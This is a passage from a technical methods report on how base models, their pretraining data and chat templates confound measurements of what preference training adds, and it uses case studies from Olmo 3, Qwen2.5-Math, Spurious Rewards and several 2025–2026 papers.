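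Suppose a team takes a base model from 20 to 60 with SFT and preference training, and takes the instruct version from 55 to 60 with preference training. The final models are equally good to deploy, but the effect of the preference data is harder to determine, because the 40-point gain includes the team's own SFT and the 5-point gain comes on top of the developer's private training. If the team scored its SFT model at 45, it could attribute 15 points to the preference stage, but it can't break down the developer's 55 in the same way.

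Starting from a base model therefore makes it clearer which training stage changed the score, if the team adds a controlled SFT stage and reports the score after it. The SFT stage in the code study separates what SFT on chosen responses adds from what DPO adds afterwards, but it can't show what a model would have learned from the pairs if it hadn't already trained on their chosen responses.

In a survey of 30 practitioners by Sivapiran and Uddin, half said they prioritize relative improvement and 40% said they prioritize absolute performance. Relative improvement is a reasonable guide to whether more training is worth the cost, but a poor way to choose between two finished models.

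### Does an effect from a base start carry over?

Many teams study a base model to learn about assistants in general. For that, the effect of preference data on the base model must at least roughly predict its effect on an instruction-tuned model.

In the code experiments, base models and their instruct versions didn't reliably change in the same direction. After SFT and DPO, HumanEval scores rose for three of the five base models and fell for two. Among the instruct versions, scores rose for one, fell for two and stayed the same for two. CodeLlama was the only family in which both versions changed in the same direction, and both got worse. Most of these changes were only a few problems, so noise probably explains some of the mismatch. Noise is a less convincing explanation for Llama 3, where the base model solved 26 more problems and the instruct model solved eight fewer.

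Whether DPO or BoNBoN scored higher on CODAL also depended on the starting model. BoNBoN scored higher in four of five model families when training started from base models, and tied in the fifth. With instruct models, DPO scored higher in three families, and BoNBoN led in the other two by at most 0.02 points.

Thakkar and colleagues' results are more encouraging for ranking datasets. BeaverTails beat HH-RLHF on AlpacaEval in all 16 comparisons, which covered every starting model, both halves of the data, and both SFT and DPO. A team that had tested only the base models would have picked the right dataset for the instruct models but badly misjudged how much the choice matters. With DPO on the helpful halves, BeaverTails led by 0.5 points when training started from the Mistral base model and by 6.4 when it started from Mistral Instruct.

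After DPO, BeaverTails did better on toxicity in six of eight comparisons. Both exceptions came from the Mistral base model, which had no instruction stage, a set-up that the team's protocol avoids. On that model, HH-RLHF's harmless half brought the score to 3.2, compared with −3.7 for BeaverTails. But the HH-RLHF model's score on the hard reasoning tasks fell from 39.5% to 14.9%, so its apparent harmlessness may come partly from general damage to the model's abilities.

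Two datasets are too few to establish that rankings transfer, especially when one gives much more informative answers than the other. A better test could take the 49 value-specific sets of pairs that Liu and colleagues applied to base models after neutral SFT and apply them to the official instruct versions of those models. This would give 49 effects from each starting point. The team could then calculate the rank correlation between the two groups of effects for each value it tests.

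Noise would limit that correlation even if the rankings transferred perfectly, so the team should also repeat the training from each starting model with a new seed. If two runs from the same starting model correlate at only 0.85, a correlation of 0.80 between the base and instruct runs would be about as high as noise allows. If the repeated runs correlate at 0.99, the same 0.80 would mean that the starting model changes the ranking.

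The team should be able to predict some failures by scoring the instruct model on each trait before any training. The scores let them see which traits the developer has already trained heavily, and the datasets for those traits are the most likely to drop in the ranking.

If the team can't run the full test, it can still train the instruction-tuned model on the two datasets that ranked first and last when training started from the base model. If their order holds, the finding has passed a basic check on the kind of model people use. If the order reverses, the team should limit its claim to training from the base model.

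## Instruction data inside base models

Many recent base models only partly fit the assumption made so far, that a base model has had little or no instruction training, as the example of Olmo 3's mid-training showed. A team that starts from one of these models avoids the developer's SFT and preference stages but may still inherit some of the same data.

### How the data gets in

Olmo 3 is the best-documented case because Ettinger and colleagues list every source in its 100 billion tokens of mid-training data. These are the relevant parts:

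| Material | Tokens | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction data | 6.1 billion | The Tulu 3 SFT data and Flan, an older instruction collection |
| Questions with answers | 13.9 billion | GPT-4o-mini (from Reddit posts), Qwen2.5 32B Instruct (from Wikipedia) and an existing synthetic set |
| Reasoning traces | 8.3 billion | GPT-4.1, o4-mini, QwQ, Gemini and others |
| Synthetic mathematics | 19.2 billion | Partly Qwen3 |

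The first three rows add up to 28.3 billion tokens, which is over a quarter of mid-training but less than 0.5% of the model's total pretraining. That is still a lot of instruction data. The first row alone contains about 16 million documents, whereas the RLHF Book calls a million prompts an excellent starting point for SFT.

Developers include instruction data and reasoning traces because they improve the model's performance. The Olmo team ran a mid-training trial with and without them, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Including them raised the average score on the team's base-model tests from 48.8 to 50.7, and mathematics improved most, from 43.1 to 48.7. The team also put trial models through SFT to check that the gains lasted, so it chose the final mixture partly for how well the model would respond to instruction tuning.

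Synthetic text can also pass an instruction-tuned model's habits to a base model. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Qwen team used Qwen2-72B-Instruct to refine existing question–answer pairs and write new ones for a mathematics corpus of 700 billion tokens. The team trained the Qwen2-Math base models on this corpus, turned them into assistants with SFT and reinforcement learning, and used the largest assistant to write more pretraining data. It then trained the Qwen2.5-Math base models on the new corpus of over 1 trillion tokens. The report doesn't give the share of synthetic text. Anyone who picks a Qwen2.5-Math base model to avoid reinforcement learning therefore gets a model trained partly on the outputs of a model that had undergone reinforcement learning.

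Question–answer data makes up 46% of the pretraining mixture for a small mathematics model in *Limite 1B* (2026). The final run used 236 billion tokens, which would include about 109 billion tokens of questions and answers if the proportions stayed the same. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes a similar practice for Ling 2.0, a much larger model family, with question–answer pairs extracted from web pages and books and new ones generated with step-by-step reasoning.

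Chat logs are harder to quantify. People post chatbot conversations online, where web crawls can collect them. Chat logs can also enter a base model's training data through SFT datasets such as Tulu 3's, which includes part of WildChat.

Liu and colleagues filtered the Tulu 3 data to build a neutral SFT stage, but Olmo 3's mid-training had already used 1.45 million documents of Tulu 3 data without that filter. Those documents included examples that Tulu 3's own developers had rejected. The filtering therefore did not control what the models had learned before SFT.

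A base model can have trained on millions of instructions without recognizing a chat template. The Olmo team removed the chat markers from its instruction data and separated the turns with blank lines. In trials that kept the special tokens, the models produced those tokens in their answers. The GSM8K score fell from 49.43 to 0, mostly because the scoring software could no longer find the answers. When the template was written in ordinary text instead, the score was 46.02.

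### Is a base model still different?

The position paper *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) discusses this objection. It accepts that the boundary between base and instruct models is fuzzy in the data, but argues that pretraining and post-training still have different aims. Pretraining text contains many correct answers, but developers don't deliberately exclude wrong ones, and some wrong answers are useful, as when a textbook shows a flawed solution to explain the mistake. Post-training data is supposed to contain only successful responses. When a base model gives a wrong answer, researchers therefore can't tell whether it failed at the task or just continued the text in a plausible way. Chan and colleagues call this the instruction-following confound.

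They tested 13 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on 7,600 pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt reads "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," and the obvious continuation, that Sam made dinner, is valid. The second prompt changes the second premise to "Sam made dinner," so the obvious continuation, that Ann had lunch, is a fallacy. Most of the models usually gave the obvious continuation for both kinds of prompt.

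The experiment tested only base models, so it can't show that instruction tuning would have prevented the fallacy. Developers also select some pretraining data for correctness. For one set of reasoning traces, the Olmo team kept only those whose answers a program could verify, and the developers of Limite 1B re-derived the answers in samples of their data. At least in mathematics, the aims of pretraining and instruction tuning overlap more than Chan and colleagues suggest.

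They also warn that findings about base models may not hold for instruct models, because a model may produce its answers differently once developers have trained it to be correct. This is another reason for the SFT stage and the final check on an instruct model recommended earlier.

### Gains from rewards that contain no information

A base model's earlier training can make useless feedback look effective. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems and replaced the usual reward for correct answers with increasingly poor substitutes. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

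| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that was the model's most common one | 24.1 |
| Nothing (random reward, half of the time) | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

The researchers then trained eight more models. All the rewards except the random one clearly helped two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models as well. The OLMo 2 models improved significantly only when rewarded for correct answers, and Llama models generally gained little or got worse with the random and wrong-answer rewards.

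The difference seems to come partly from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit, learned in pretraining, of writing Python code in its answers. It did this in 65% of them, although it had no way to run the code. It got 61% of the answers with code right, compared with 28% of the others. (One of the paper's tables gives 35% instead of 28%, but only 28% fits the overall score.) Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

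Before training with rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 15 points higher when it was made to begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python". The same opening lowered the score of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B by 19.4 points and that of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 21.6. Rewards improved both Qwen models, but 58% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain came from problems where it switched from words to code, while 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's gain came from problems where it switched from code to words.

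A random reward favours good and bad answers equally, so it is less obvious how it can strengthen a habit. The first version of the paper left the mechanism open. In the revised version of February 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. Without clipping, the random updates cancel out on average. Clipping shifts this balance towards tokens that already have a high probability. When they turned clipping off, the consistent gains disappeared, although scores in individual runs still rose or fell by chance.

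Other researchers blame contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems in pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues this, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to memorized answers. But *Spurious Rewards Paradox* counts a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also include problems it solved by switching to code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training data doesn't overlap with that of Qwen2.5-Math, because none of its datasets are among the listed sources. This is weak evidence, since Yang and colleagues describe the pretraining corpus mostly by type of source.

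The original results give some support to both explanations. Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when the numbers in familiar problems changed, which is hard to explain by memorized answers. On the 2024 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the random and wrong-answer rewards each added about 10 points. On the 2025 problems, which postdate the models' knowledge cutoff, the substitute rewards changed the score by only −0.4 to 4.5 points. The smaller gains in 2025 would fit contamination, but each year has only 30 problems.

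Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a simpler objection: papers like this one measure the starting scores incorrectly. Yang and colleagues report 55.4% on MATH for the same base model, with worked examples in the prompt. The two tests aren't identical, but the comparison suggests a better prompt alone could account for about 6 points of each gain.

However this dispute is resolved, a team that tested only Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and only with the reward for correct answers, would credit that reward with the full 29.1-point gain. Training with the random reward produced a gain of 21.4 points without any information about which answers were correct, leaving a difference of 7.7. This subtraction is rough, because the two rewards may work differently. When the reward was for correct answers, the model's use of code first rose and then declined as it got better at reasoning in words.

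PPO also uses clipping, so random reward model scores could have a similar effect. DPO has no clipping, but it can still amplify habits that the base model already has. If a preference dataset happens to make such a habit more common, the dataset will look good on a model that benefits from the habit and bad on one that doesn't.

### The same preference data on Llama and Gemma

Base families also differ in values, and training on the same preference pairs doesn't always remove the difference. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. Llama-based models gave higher ranks to words about individual goals, such as "success", and Gemma-based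 models to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". One developer had trained a reward model on each base with the same preference data. The Llama-based model scored variations of "Freedom" highest, and the Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest.

For a controlled comparison, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and the instruct version of Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. With 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start and narrowed during the first third of training, but it never closed. Mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. However, a Qwen-based reward model trained on 100,000 pairs still differed from both the Llama and Gemma models.

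The gap narrowed because the same data pushed the two models in opposite directions. Among the words whose ranks changed most, the Gemma model's scores rose for words about individual goals, while the Llama model's rose for words about relationships. A team that tested only one model could conclude that the dataset teaches either independence or the value of relationships, depending on the model.

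Both starting models were instruct models, but Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities that the pretrained versions gave to the same kinds of words. The bias therefore existed before the developers' post-training, although later training may have strengthened it.

They also compared pairs of instruct models from the two families, using the same calculation as the earlier u(y) for each token. The result can be huge for tokens that neither model would produce, so they multiplied it by the average of the two models' probabilities for that token. A team that computes u(y) for single words should apply the same weighting. On this measure, Llama favoured "Freedom" over "Love" relative to Gemma in all 21 pairings, which covered models from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

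These results concern reward models and mostly one-word answers, so they don't show how much a DPO-trained assistant would differ. The model family's bias could enter twice with PPO, through the starting model and through a reward model built on the same family.

Liu and colleagues give some reason to expect more agreement between model families on how values relate to one another. For each value, they computed the average difference in a model's internal activations between responses that support the value and responses that oppose it. They then measured which values had similar differences. These patterns of similarity had an average rank correlation of 0.84 across their Olmo 3 and Qwen3 models and two training methods. Two families can therefore organize values similarly even if one favours freedom and the other favours love.

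### Controls for the base model's history

A team can start with a model whose pretraining data is public, such as Olmo 3, and search that data for the preference dataset and for examples of the trait. Finding them doesn't show that they had an effect. The Olmo team found that all of GSM8K had leaked into its mid-training data, but the model scored better on GSM8K when trained on the cleaned data. One explanation is that the leaked problems were in a different format from the test. As with SFT data, a search can also miss habits inherited from the models that wrote the text.

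Olmo 3's intermediate checkpoints allow a more direct test. The team can apply the same SFT and preference data to the checkpoint from just before mid-training and to the finished base model. If the effects differ, mid-training is probably involved, but its instruction data may not be the reason, because mid-training also adds code and mathematics. The earlier checkpoint is also weaker, and the web text it was trained on may still include questions with answers and chat logs.

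Ettinger and colleagues saw such a difference when they applied reinforcement learning to two early mid-trained models. The one with too little reasoning data didn't learn to write longer answers or check its work. To isolate the effect of instruction data, a team with enough computing power could copy the Olmo team's small trials, which compare training on 10 billion tokens of web text with training on an equal mixture of web text and the dataset being tested. The team would then give each model the same SFT and preference training.

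Testing several model families is the best protection against a result that is specific to one model. It helps less if the families share training data. Qwen models generated some of the mathematics, questions and reasoning traces in Olmo 3's training data, so similar results from Olmo 3 and Qwen3 are weaker evidence than similar results from two unrelated models. If results differ between families, the team knows that the effect isn't general but still has to find out why.

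The experiment should include the control with randomly swapped labels for every model family, because training on those labels may improve one model even if it does nothing to another. For DPO, the optimum under random labels is the reference model, because the earlier formula leaves the odds unchanged when preferences are evenly split. A consistent gain from random labels would therefore have to come from a side effect of training rather than from the preferences.

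If the sham data produces no gain, that is weaker evidence than it seems, because random rewards can also fail when the model has no useful habit for them to amplify. Shao and colleagues explain the flat results for OLMo 2 this way. Ettinger and colleagues also saw no improvement when they trained Olmo 3 with random rewards, but they took this as evidence that the test problems hadn't leaked into the model's training data.

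## Evaluating a base model through a chat template

To compute a gain, the team needs to score the base model before training it, though it hasn't yet been trained to answer questions. The base model may fail because of the chat template itself if the team uses the trained model's template to give both models the same input. That failure lowers the base model's score, so any later training that teaches the template looks like an improvement in whatever the test measures.

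### How one question fails

When the Llama 3 base model is given the earlier question about the capital of France in the Llama 3 chat format, it first looks up an embedding for each token, which is a row of numbers in a table with one row per vocabulary item. The rows for "capital" and "France" reflect how those words were used in the pretraining text. The markers that open a header, close it and end a turn never appeared in that text, so their rows still hold roughly their initial values, such as random numbers. The base model therefore gets the word "user", the question and the word "assistant", with noise in place of the markers.

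The base model can use only the ordinary words in the prompt. It may write "Paris", but it may also write a second question, because lists of questions are common on the web, or write "user" and "assistant" again.

Even if a base model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, it probably won't stop there. Generation ends when the model produces the end-of-turn token or reaches a length limit. Each step of pretraining makes the actual next token more likely and all others less likely. The end-of-turn token never appears in the pretraining text, so the base model hardly ever produces it, and may go on to name the capitals of Germany and Spain and continue until it reaches the limit.

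In the last step, scoring, the base model gets no credit for "Paris" under any of three methods. A program that extracts the last answer in the output returns "Madrid", one that looks for a boxed answer returns nothing, and a judge model that compares the output with a tidy reply will rate the tidy reply higher.

The scoring software can also fail on good output. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), about two large coding models, describes a bug in widely used open-source parsers, which split a model's output into reasoning, reply and tool calls. The parsers were written for output that arrives one token at a time. When several tokens arrived together, the parsers silently dropped any text after a boundary marker, which looked just like a model misusing its special tokens. Reading a few dozen raw outputs is the quickest way to tell which kind of failure has occurred.

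In safety tests, a template failure can make the base model look safer than it is. Suppose a base model gets 100 harmful requests through a template and produces 60 loops of repeated text and 40 answers, of which 10 refuse and 30 comply. A judge that looks for harmful content will rate 70% of the outputs safe. Now suppose SFT teaches the model only the format. All 100 outputs are now answers, and a quarter of them still refuse, so the safe share falls to 25%. SFT appears to have made the model much less safe, although the model is as inclined to refuse as before. A judge that counts refusals would instead show a rise from 10% to 25%. Papers should therefore report how many outputs were answers alongside the score.

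### Four starting scores for the same model

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much the prompt alone can change a base model's score. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks with four prompts. One was the question alone. Another was Qwen's chat template, with an instruction to reason step by step and put the answer in a box. A third had four solved examples before the question. The fourth was the R1 template from DeepSeek's work on reinforcement learning without SFT. This template describes in ordinary words a conversation in which an assistant thinks and then answers, with tags around each part.

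The last column of the table shows the gain a team would report for a hypothetical trained model with an average score of 50.

| Prompt for the base model | Average score | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 38.2 | 11.8 |
| Qwen's chat template | 26.5 | 23.5 |
| Four solved examples | 23.8 | 26.2 |
| R1 template | 0.0 | 50.0 |

(The paper gives 0.2 as the score on AIME 2024 for the question alone. It should almost certainly be 20.0, which fits the average of 38.2. One attempt at each of 30 problems can't produce a score of 0.2%.)

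All four gains would be arithmetically correct, though the largest is more than four times the smallest. A reader who sees only "improves on the base model by 26 points" can't tell that more than half of the improvement came from deleting the examples from the prompt.

The R1 template is ordinary text, so untrained special tokens can't explain the score of zero. The model did much better with Qwen's template, which contains special tokens. Replacing special tokens with plain words therefore doesn't guarantee that a template will work. Liu and colleagues call the problem a mismatch between model and template, which is a fair description but doesn't explain the mechanism.

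Prompting with the question alone gave the best score on all five benchmarks, but the ranking of the other prompts varied by benchmark. On MATH-500, a prompt with four examples scored 61.6 and Qwen's template scored 50.6, while on AIME 2024 the four examples scored 3.3 and the template 16.7.

The MATH-500 score is also relevant to the dispute about random rewards. Shao and colleagues reported a starting score of 49.4% for this model, but Liu and colleagues got 69.0% from it without any training by prompting it with the question alone. With 69.0% as the starting score, the random reward would have added 1.8 points instead of 21.4, and the reward for correct answers 9.5 instead of 29.1. These figures are rough because the two papers' test set-ups differ, but they support Chandak, Goel and Prabhu's objection to such starting scores and suggest that the error could be about 20 points rather than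 the 6 estimated earlier. Training with random rewards may mostly have led the model to behave as it would have with a simpler prompt and no training.

Liu and colleagues saw something similar when they ran reinforcement learning on the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Before training, the model scored 7.9 with the R1 template, 24.2 with Qwen's template and 33.1 with the question alone. With suitable training questions, all three runs ended at about 40, so the gains were about 32, 16 and 7 points. The researchers think the template destroys an ability that the training then rebuilds.

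The template also changed which training questions worked best. With the R1 template, the model scored lower after training on narrow sets of questions than on a broad set. With Qwen's template, it reached its best final score after training on GSM8K, which has only grade-school problems, even though the tests were far harder. If preference datasets behave the same way, the ranking of two datasets could depend on the template. The experiment used one small model trained with verifiable rewards, so this is untested for preference data, but close comparisons are worth repeating with a second template.

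### Base models that need a template

Some base models should still be evaluated with a template. Qwen2.5 is unusual in not needing one, probably because its pretraining included so many questions with answers. Liu and colleagues gave 500 mathematics questions to six base models and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each output answered the question, even incorrectly, or just continued the text. The Qwen2.5 models answered every question without a template. Llama 3.1 8B and the two DeepSeek models answered more often with the R1 template, and DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest answer rate of the six without one.

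The template that reduced Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score to zero was thus the right choice for Llama. Comparing the two families with one shared prompt will disadvantage one of them, whichever prompt is used, so giving every model the same input doesn't by itself make a comparison fair.

A template can help even a Qwen2.5 base model when the task is different. In *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Lopo, Habibi and colleagues (2025) gave the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) English prompts that asked for a reply in another language. They checked the language of the replies line by line and word by word, and computed a combined pass rate.

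| Model and prompt | Combined | By line | By word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, no template | 29.4% | 19.8% | 73.5% |
| Base, question-and-answer template | 44.7% | 35.4% | 75.9% |
| Base, with five examples | 56.8% | 50.6% | 76.2% |
| Instruct, chat template | 63.0% | 57.7% | 79.5% |
| Instruct, with five examples | 63.5% | 58.8% | 75.3% |

The template raised all three measures for the base model, and the examples raised them further. For the instruct model, the examples hardly changed the combined rate and lowered the word-level rate by about 4 points.

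The gap between base and instruct models depends heavily on the prompt. Without a template for the base model, the instruct model leads by 33.6 points. When both get five examples, it leads by less than 7 points. Using the first figure would overestimate the effect of Qwen's post-training about fivefold. The second figure may be too low, though. Each example showed an English request with a reply in another language, which is what the test measures, so the examples may have taught the base model the skill as well as the format.

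### A baseline that its own researchers rejected

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights*, had to choose between a baseline that would make their method look better and one that would give a fair comparison. They study diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over many passes instead of writing from left to right. Developers often build these from an ordinary base model. Qin and colleagues take the weight changes from instruction-tuning the ordinary model and add them to the diffusion base model, without further training.

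Measuring the improvement required a starting score for the diffusion model. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion, that score depended heavily on the prompt. The last row of the table gives the average of the published scores on eight tests, including the five shown.

| Test | Base, plain prompt | Base, chat template | After adding the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 64.7 | 78.2 | 89.5 |
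| MATH-500 | 51.2 | 59.8 | 71.6 |
| HumanEval (code) | 77.4 | 4.9 | 75.0 |
| MBPP (code) | 82.0 | 13.2 | 81.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 34.3 | 9.1 | 37.4 |
| Average of eight tests | 45.0 | 23.0 | 48.3 |

The embeddings of the two chat markers in this base model are exactly zero. Their vocabulary slots held an image token and a padding token in the model it came from, and the developers trained the markers' embeddings only at the instruct stage. Without a signal for the end of the user's turn, the base model repeatedly wrote the role labels as ordinary text. Qin and colleagues have no score for it on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, because under some settings the repetitive output would have made the run take more than four days.

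They rejected the templated score as a baseline because it reflects "a missing interface rather than the Base's ability" and would inflate their gains. In the table, the average gain is 3.3 points over the plain-prompt baseline and 25.3 over the templated one. On HumanEval, the templated baseline would have turned a 2.4-point loss into a 70.1-point gain.

The template raised both mathematics scores, however, so the plain baseline makes the method look more effective on those tests than the templated baseline would. If each test uses whichever prompt scored higher, the base model averages 47.8, and the gain shrinks to about half a point. That is a harsh standard, because the prompt is chosen after the scores are known. The eight-test average also excludes the two tests where the method helped most. Compared with the plain-prompt baseline, the method raised the score on IFEval, a test of following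 instructions, from 28.2 to 65.7, and the MMLU score from 38.4 to 72.4.

The 3-billion-parameter version, whose marker embeddings aren't zero, lost much less from the template. Its average over nine tests fell from 38.0 to 30.7. It isn't certain that the nonzero embeddings explain the smaller loss, because the paper describes the template used in this comparison in two different ways.

The base version of DreamReasoner-8B, another model in the study, had similar trouble with a different part of the template. It had not been trained on the markers that enclose the reasoning and repeated them until it ran out of tokens. Qin and colleagues gave it the plain problem too.

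### Gains that only repair the format

Instruction-tuned models can fail in the same way, and the failures can make a useless method look good. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, reran a study that claimed to improve language models by skipping or repeating some of their layers. A small network, the router, picks the layers for each question. In the paper's tables, "BASE" means that a model ran its layers in the normal order, and all six models are instruction-tuned.

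The original prompt asked for the answer in a box and showed the format with the word "ANSWER" inside it. Qwen3-8B copied that word into the box in 43.8% of its outputs. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct tended to reason in prose until it reached the 50-token limit, so 99.5% of its outputs contained no box and its accuracy was 0.1%. When Westerhoff and colleagues added one solved example, the question "What is 1+1?" with a 2 in the box, accuracy rose to 22.6%. Practically all of that rise came from the format, since the example would hardly have taught the model mathematics.

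The router's gains also came from repairing answers that the prompt had garbled, not from choosing layers for each question. With the original prompt and data, the router improved only the models with garbled answers, and using one fixed sequence of layers for every question improved them more. Adding the one-line 1+1 example to the prompt repaired the answers better than the router did, and with that example in place, neither method improved any model.

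Preference data could produce the same illusion. If the chosen responses are tidier than the rejected ones, or state the answer sooner, training on them will raise the score of any model that was losing points because the parser couldn't find its answers. The team would then report better reasoning or more helpfulness when the dataset had mainly taught the model where to put its answer.

Westerhoff and colleagues also tested the chat template separately, with the same wording and 200 questions per model. It lowered accuracy for all six models, all of which had been trained with chat templates. The drop ranged from 0.5 points for Qwen3-8B to 39.0 points for Qwen3-32B, which fell from 40.0% to 1.0%. The 50-token limit probably explains much of this, since chat assistants tend to explain before they answer.

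Another result for Qwen3-32B shows that the template alone didn't cause the poor score. When the 1+1 example appeared inside the template as an earlier exchange between user and assistant, rather than within one long user message, the model reached 51.4%, its best result with any of six prompts. The wording, grading and number of questions also differed, so this figure isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one. But reporting only that an evaluation "used the chat template" leaves out details that can greatly affect the score.

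### Training the markers

A team that trains a base model to use a chat template has to give the template's markers useful embeddings. Random starting values sometimes work. Poolside's two Laguna models both had new markers for turns, reasoning and tool calls, and the embeddings of these markers stayed random throughout pretraining. The smaller model, with 33 billion parameters, learned to use them without trouble. In the larger model, with 226 billion, the mismatch between these embeddings and those of ordinary tokens made training unstable. Update sizes spiked, and some experts (subnetworks that each process only some tokens) stopped being used.

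Poolside fixed this in two stages. First, it set each marker's embedding to the average of the embeddings of the ordinary pieces that spell it. For example, the embedding of the marker that opens a reasoning block became the average of those for "<th", "ink" and ">". Poolside then trained only the input embeddings and the output layer for 100 steps, so that the markers could adapt before the rest of the model did. It reports that this gave the most stable training and the fewest badly formatted tool calls, but it publishes no figures for the alternatives.

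Many teams, including Thakkar and colleagues, train only small added matrices called adapters. The embeddings and output layer often stay frozen. The adapter can still learn to respond to a marker if the marker's fixed embedding is distinctive. But if two markers have identical embeddings, such as rows of zeros, the model can tell them apart only by their position and the surrounding words. A frozen output layer can also make it hard for the model to select the end-of-turn token and stop.

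A small test by Qin and colleagues suggests how serious this can be. They added another model's instruction-tuning changes to Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion but left its chat markers' embeddings and output layer at their base-model values. With Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion's own template, 12 of 20 outputs still ended in loops, and the score was 17.9. They then switched to the other model's template, whose markers had the same places in both vocabularies, so their embeddings had received the changes. Only one output looped, and the score rose to 60.8. The method added existing changes instead of training new ones, so training an adapter might work better. But the safest course is to train the markers' embeddings and the output layer together with the adapter, or to use a template of ordinary words.

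The model should learn the role of the markers during SFT, because DPO is bad at teaching a model to stop. SFT makes the end-of-turn token more likely after every response, whereas DPO makes it more likely after the chosen response and less likely after the rejected one. These two DPO effects have the same weight at the start of training and act on the same row of the output layer, so they largely cancel. The SFT code also has to include the end-of-turn token in the loss, or the model won't learn to produce it.

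Finally, the template has to be the same in training and testing, down to the spaces. Poolside warns that a missing newline or an extra space can make a trained model significantly worse. Its software rebuilds the whole conversation after each step of reinforcement learning and checks that the text matches exactly. A team with one template can do the same check once, by printing the token IDs of a training example and a test prompt and comparing them up to the start of the reply.

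### Choosing a prompt for the baseline

There is no prompt that suits every purpose, because "the base model's score" can mean several things.

If the claim is that training adds something that good prompting can't, the base model should get the best prompt the team can find. The team should choose each model's prompt from the same list, using questions that aren't in the final test. Otherwise, the model tried with more prompts will gain more from luck. With 200 questions and a score of about 40%, the standard error is about 3.5 points. The best of six equally good prompts would then seem up to 4 points better than it is, though less if they all fail on the same questions.

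Giving both models the same plain prompt is simpler and needs no search, but it can underestimate the trained model, which may have learned to show its new behaviour only after the assistant's header. Testing both models with both prompts is the most informative option. If the gain is large with the template and disappears with the plain prompt, the training may have taught little beyond the template, or the trained behaviour may depend on the template, and the raw outputs will usually show which is the case.

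Solved examples in the prompt can be an easy way to teach a format, but a base model tends to continue the series by inventing another question and answering that too. Westerhoff and colleagues dealt with this by cutting each output after the first complete answer. The examples can also demonstrate the trait under study, as in the language test by Lopo and colleagues. For a study of refusal, examples like the sum of 1 and 1 are much safer than polite refusals.

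The team can also write the beginning of the reply, so that the model only has to fill in the answer. For Qwen3-8B, Westerhoff and colleagues found that this cut the share of outputs without a boxed answer from 91.2% to zero and raised accuracy from 5.1% to 31.6%. The method works well for questions with short answers, but it would distort the result of a safety test, because an opening that leads into an answer makes a refusal less likely.

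Likelihood scoring does not require the model to generate text. The team computes the probability that the model gives to each possible answer and takes the highest, so it has no output to parse and does not need the model to stop. Westerhoff and colleagues scored MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters. But the probabilities still depend on the prompt, and a model can give a letter a higher probability for reasons unrelated to the question. On this test, the layer sequences they found had adapted to the position of the right answer and not to its content. Preference data adds a further problem, because a model can give a cautious response a higher probability than a reckless one and still generate neither.

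When the team measures the effect of preference data against the SFT-only control recommended earlier, most template failures disappear from both scores, because the SFT model has already learned the template. The team can check this by measuring how often each model gives a complete answer that ends properly. If the SFT model does so 97% of the time and the preference-trained model 98%, format can explain very little of the gain. If the rates are 70% and 98%, the SFT stage was too short or the template is faulty. The raw base model's score, reported separately, should come from its best prompt.

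This check is still needed when comparing two preference datasets from the same starting model. Even a bad baseline cancels out when both models share it, but one dataset may teach the format better than the other. Suppose the model trained on dataset A gives a readable answer to 95% of the questions and gets 60% of those right, while the model trained on B gives a readable answer to 80% and gets 65% of those right. A scores 57% overall and B scores 52%, even though B's readable answers are more often correct.

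### Splitting a gain into format and data

With the right controls, the team can divide a gain by measuring the score at each step between the untreated model and the final one. In this hypothetical example, a careless paper would report a gain of 40 points from preference data:

| Model and prompt | Score | Increase | Source of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, chat template | 12 | | |
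| Base model, best plain prompt | 30 | 18 | A readable prompt, without training |
| Neutral SFT model, chat template | 41 | 11 | SFT |
| Preference training, half the labels swapped | 43 | 2 | More training on the same texts |
| Preference training, real labels | 52 | 9 | The preferences |

Only 9 of the 40 points come from the preferences. Format accounts for at least 18, because a better prompt might recover more and some of the SFT gain is also format. The same method applies to the Qwen2.5-Math-7B example. A model that rises from 26.5 with Qwen's template to 50 gains 23.5 points, but removing the template alone would give 11.7 of them.

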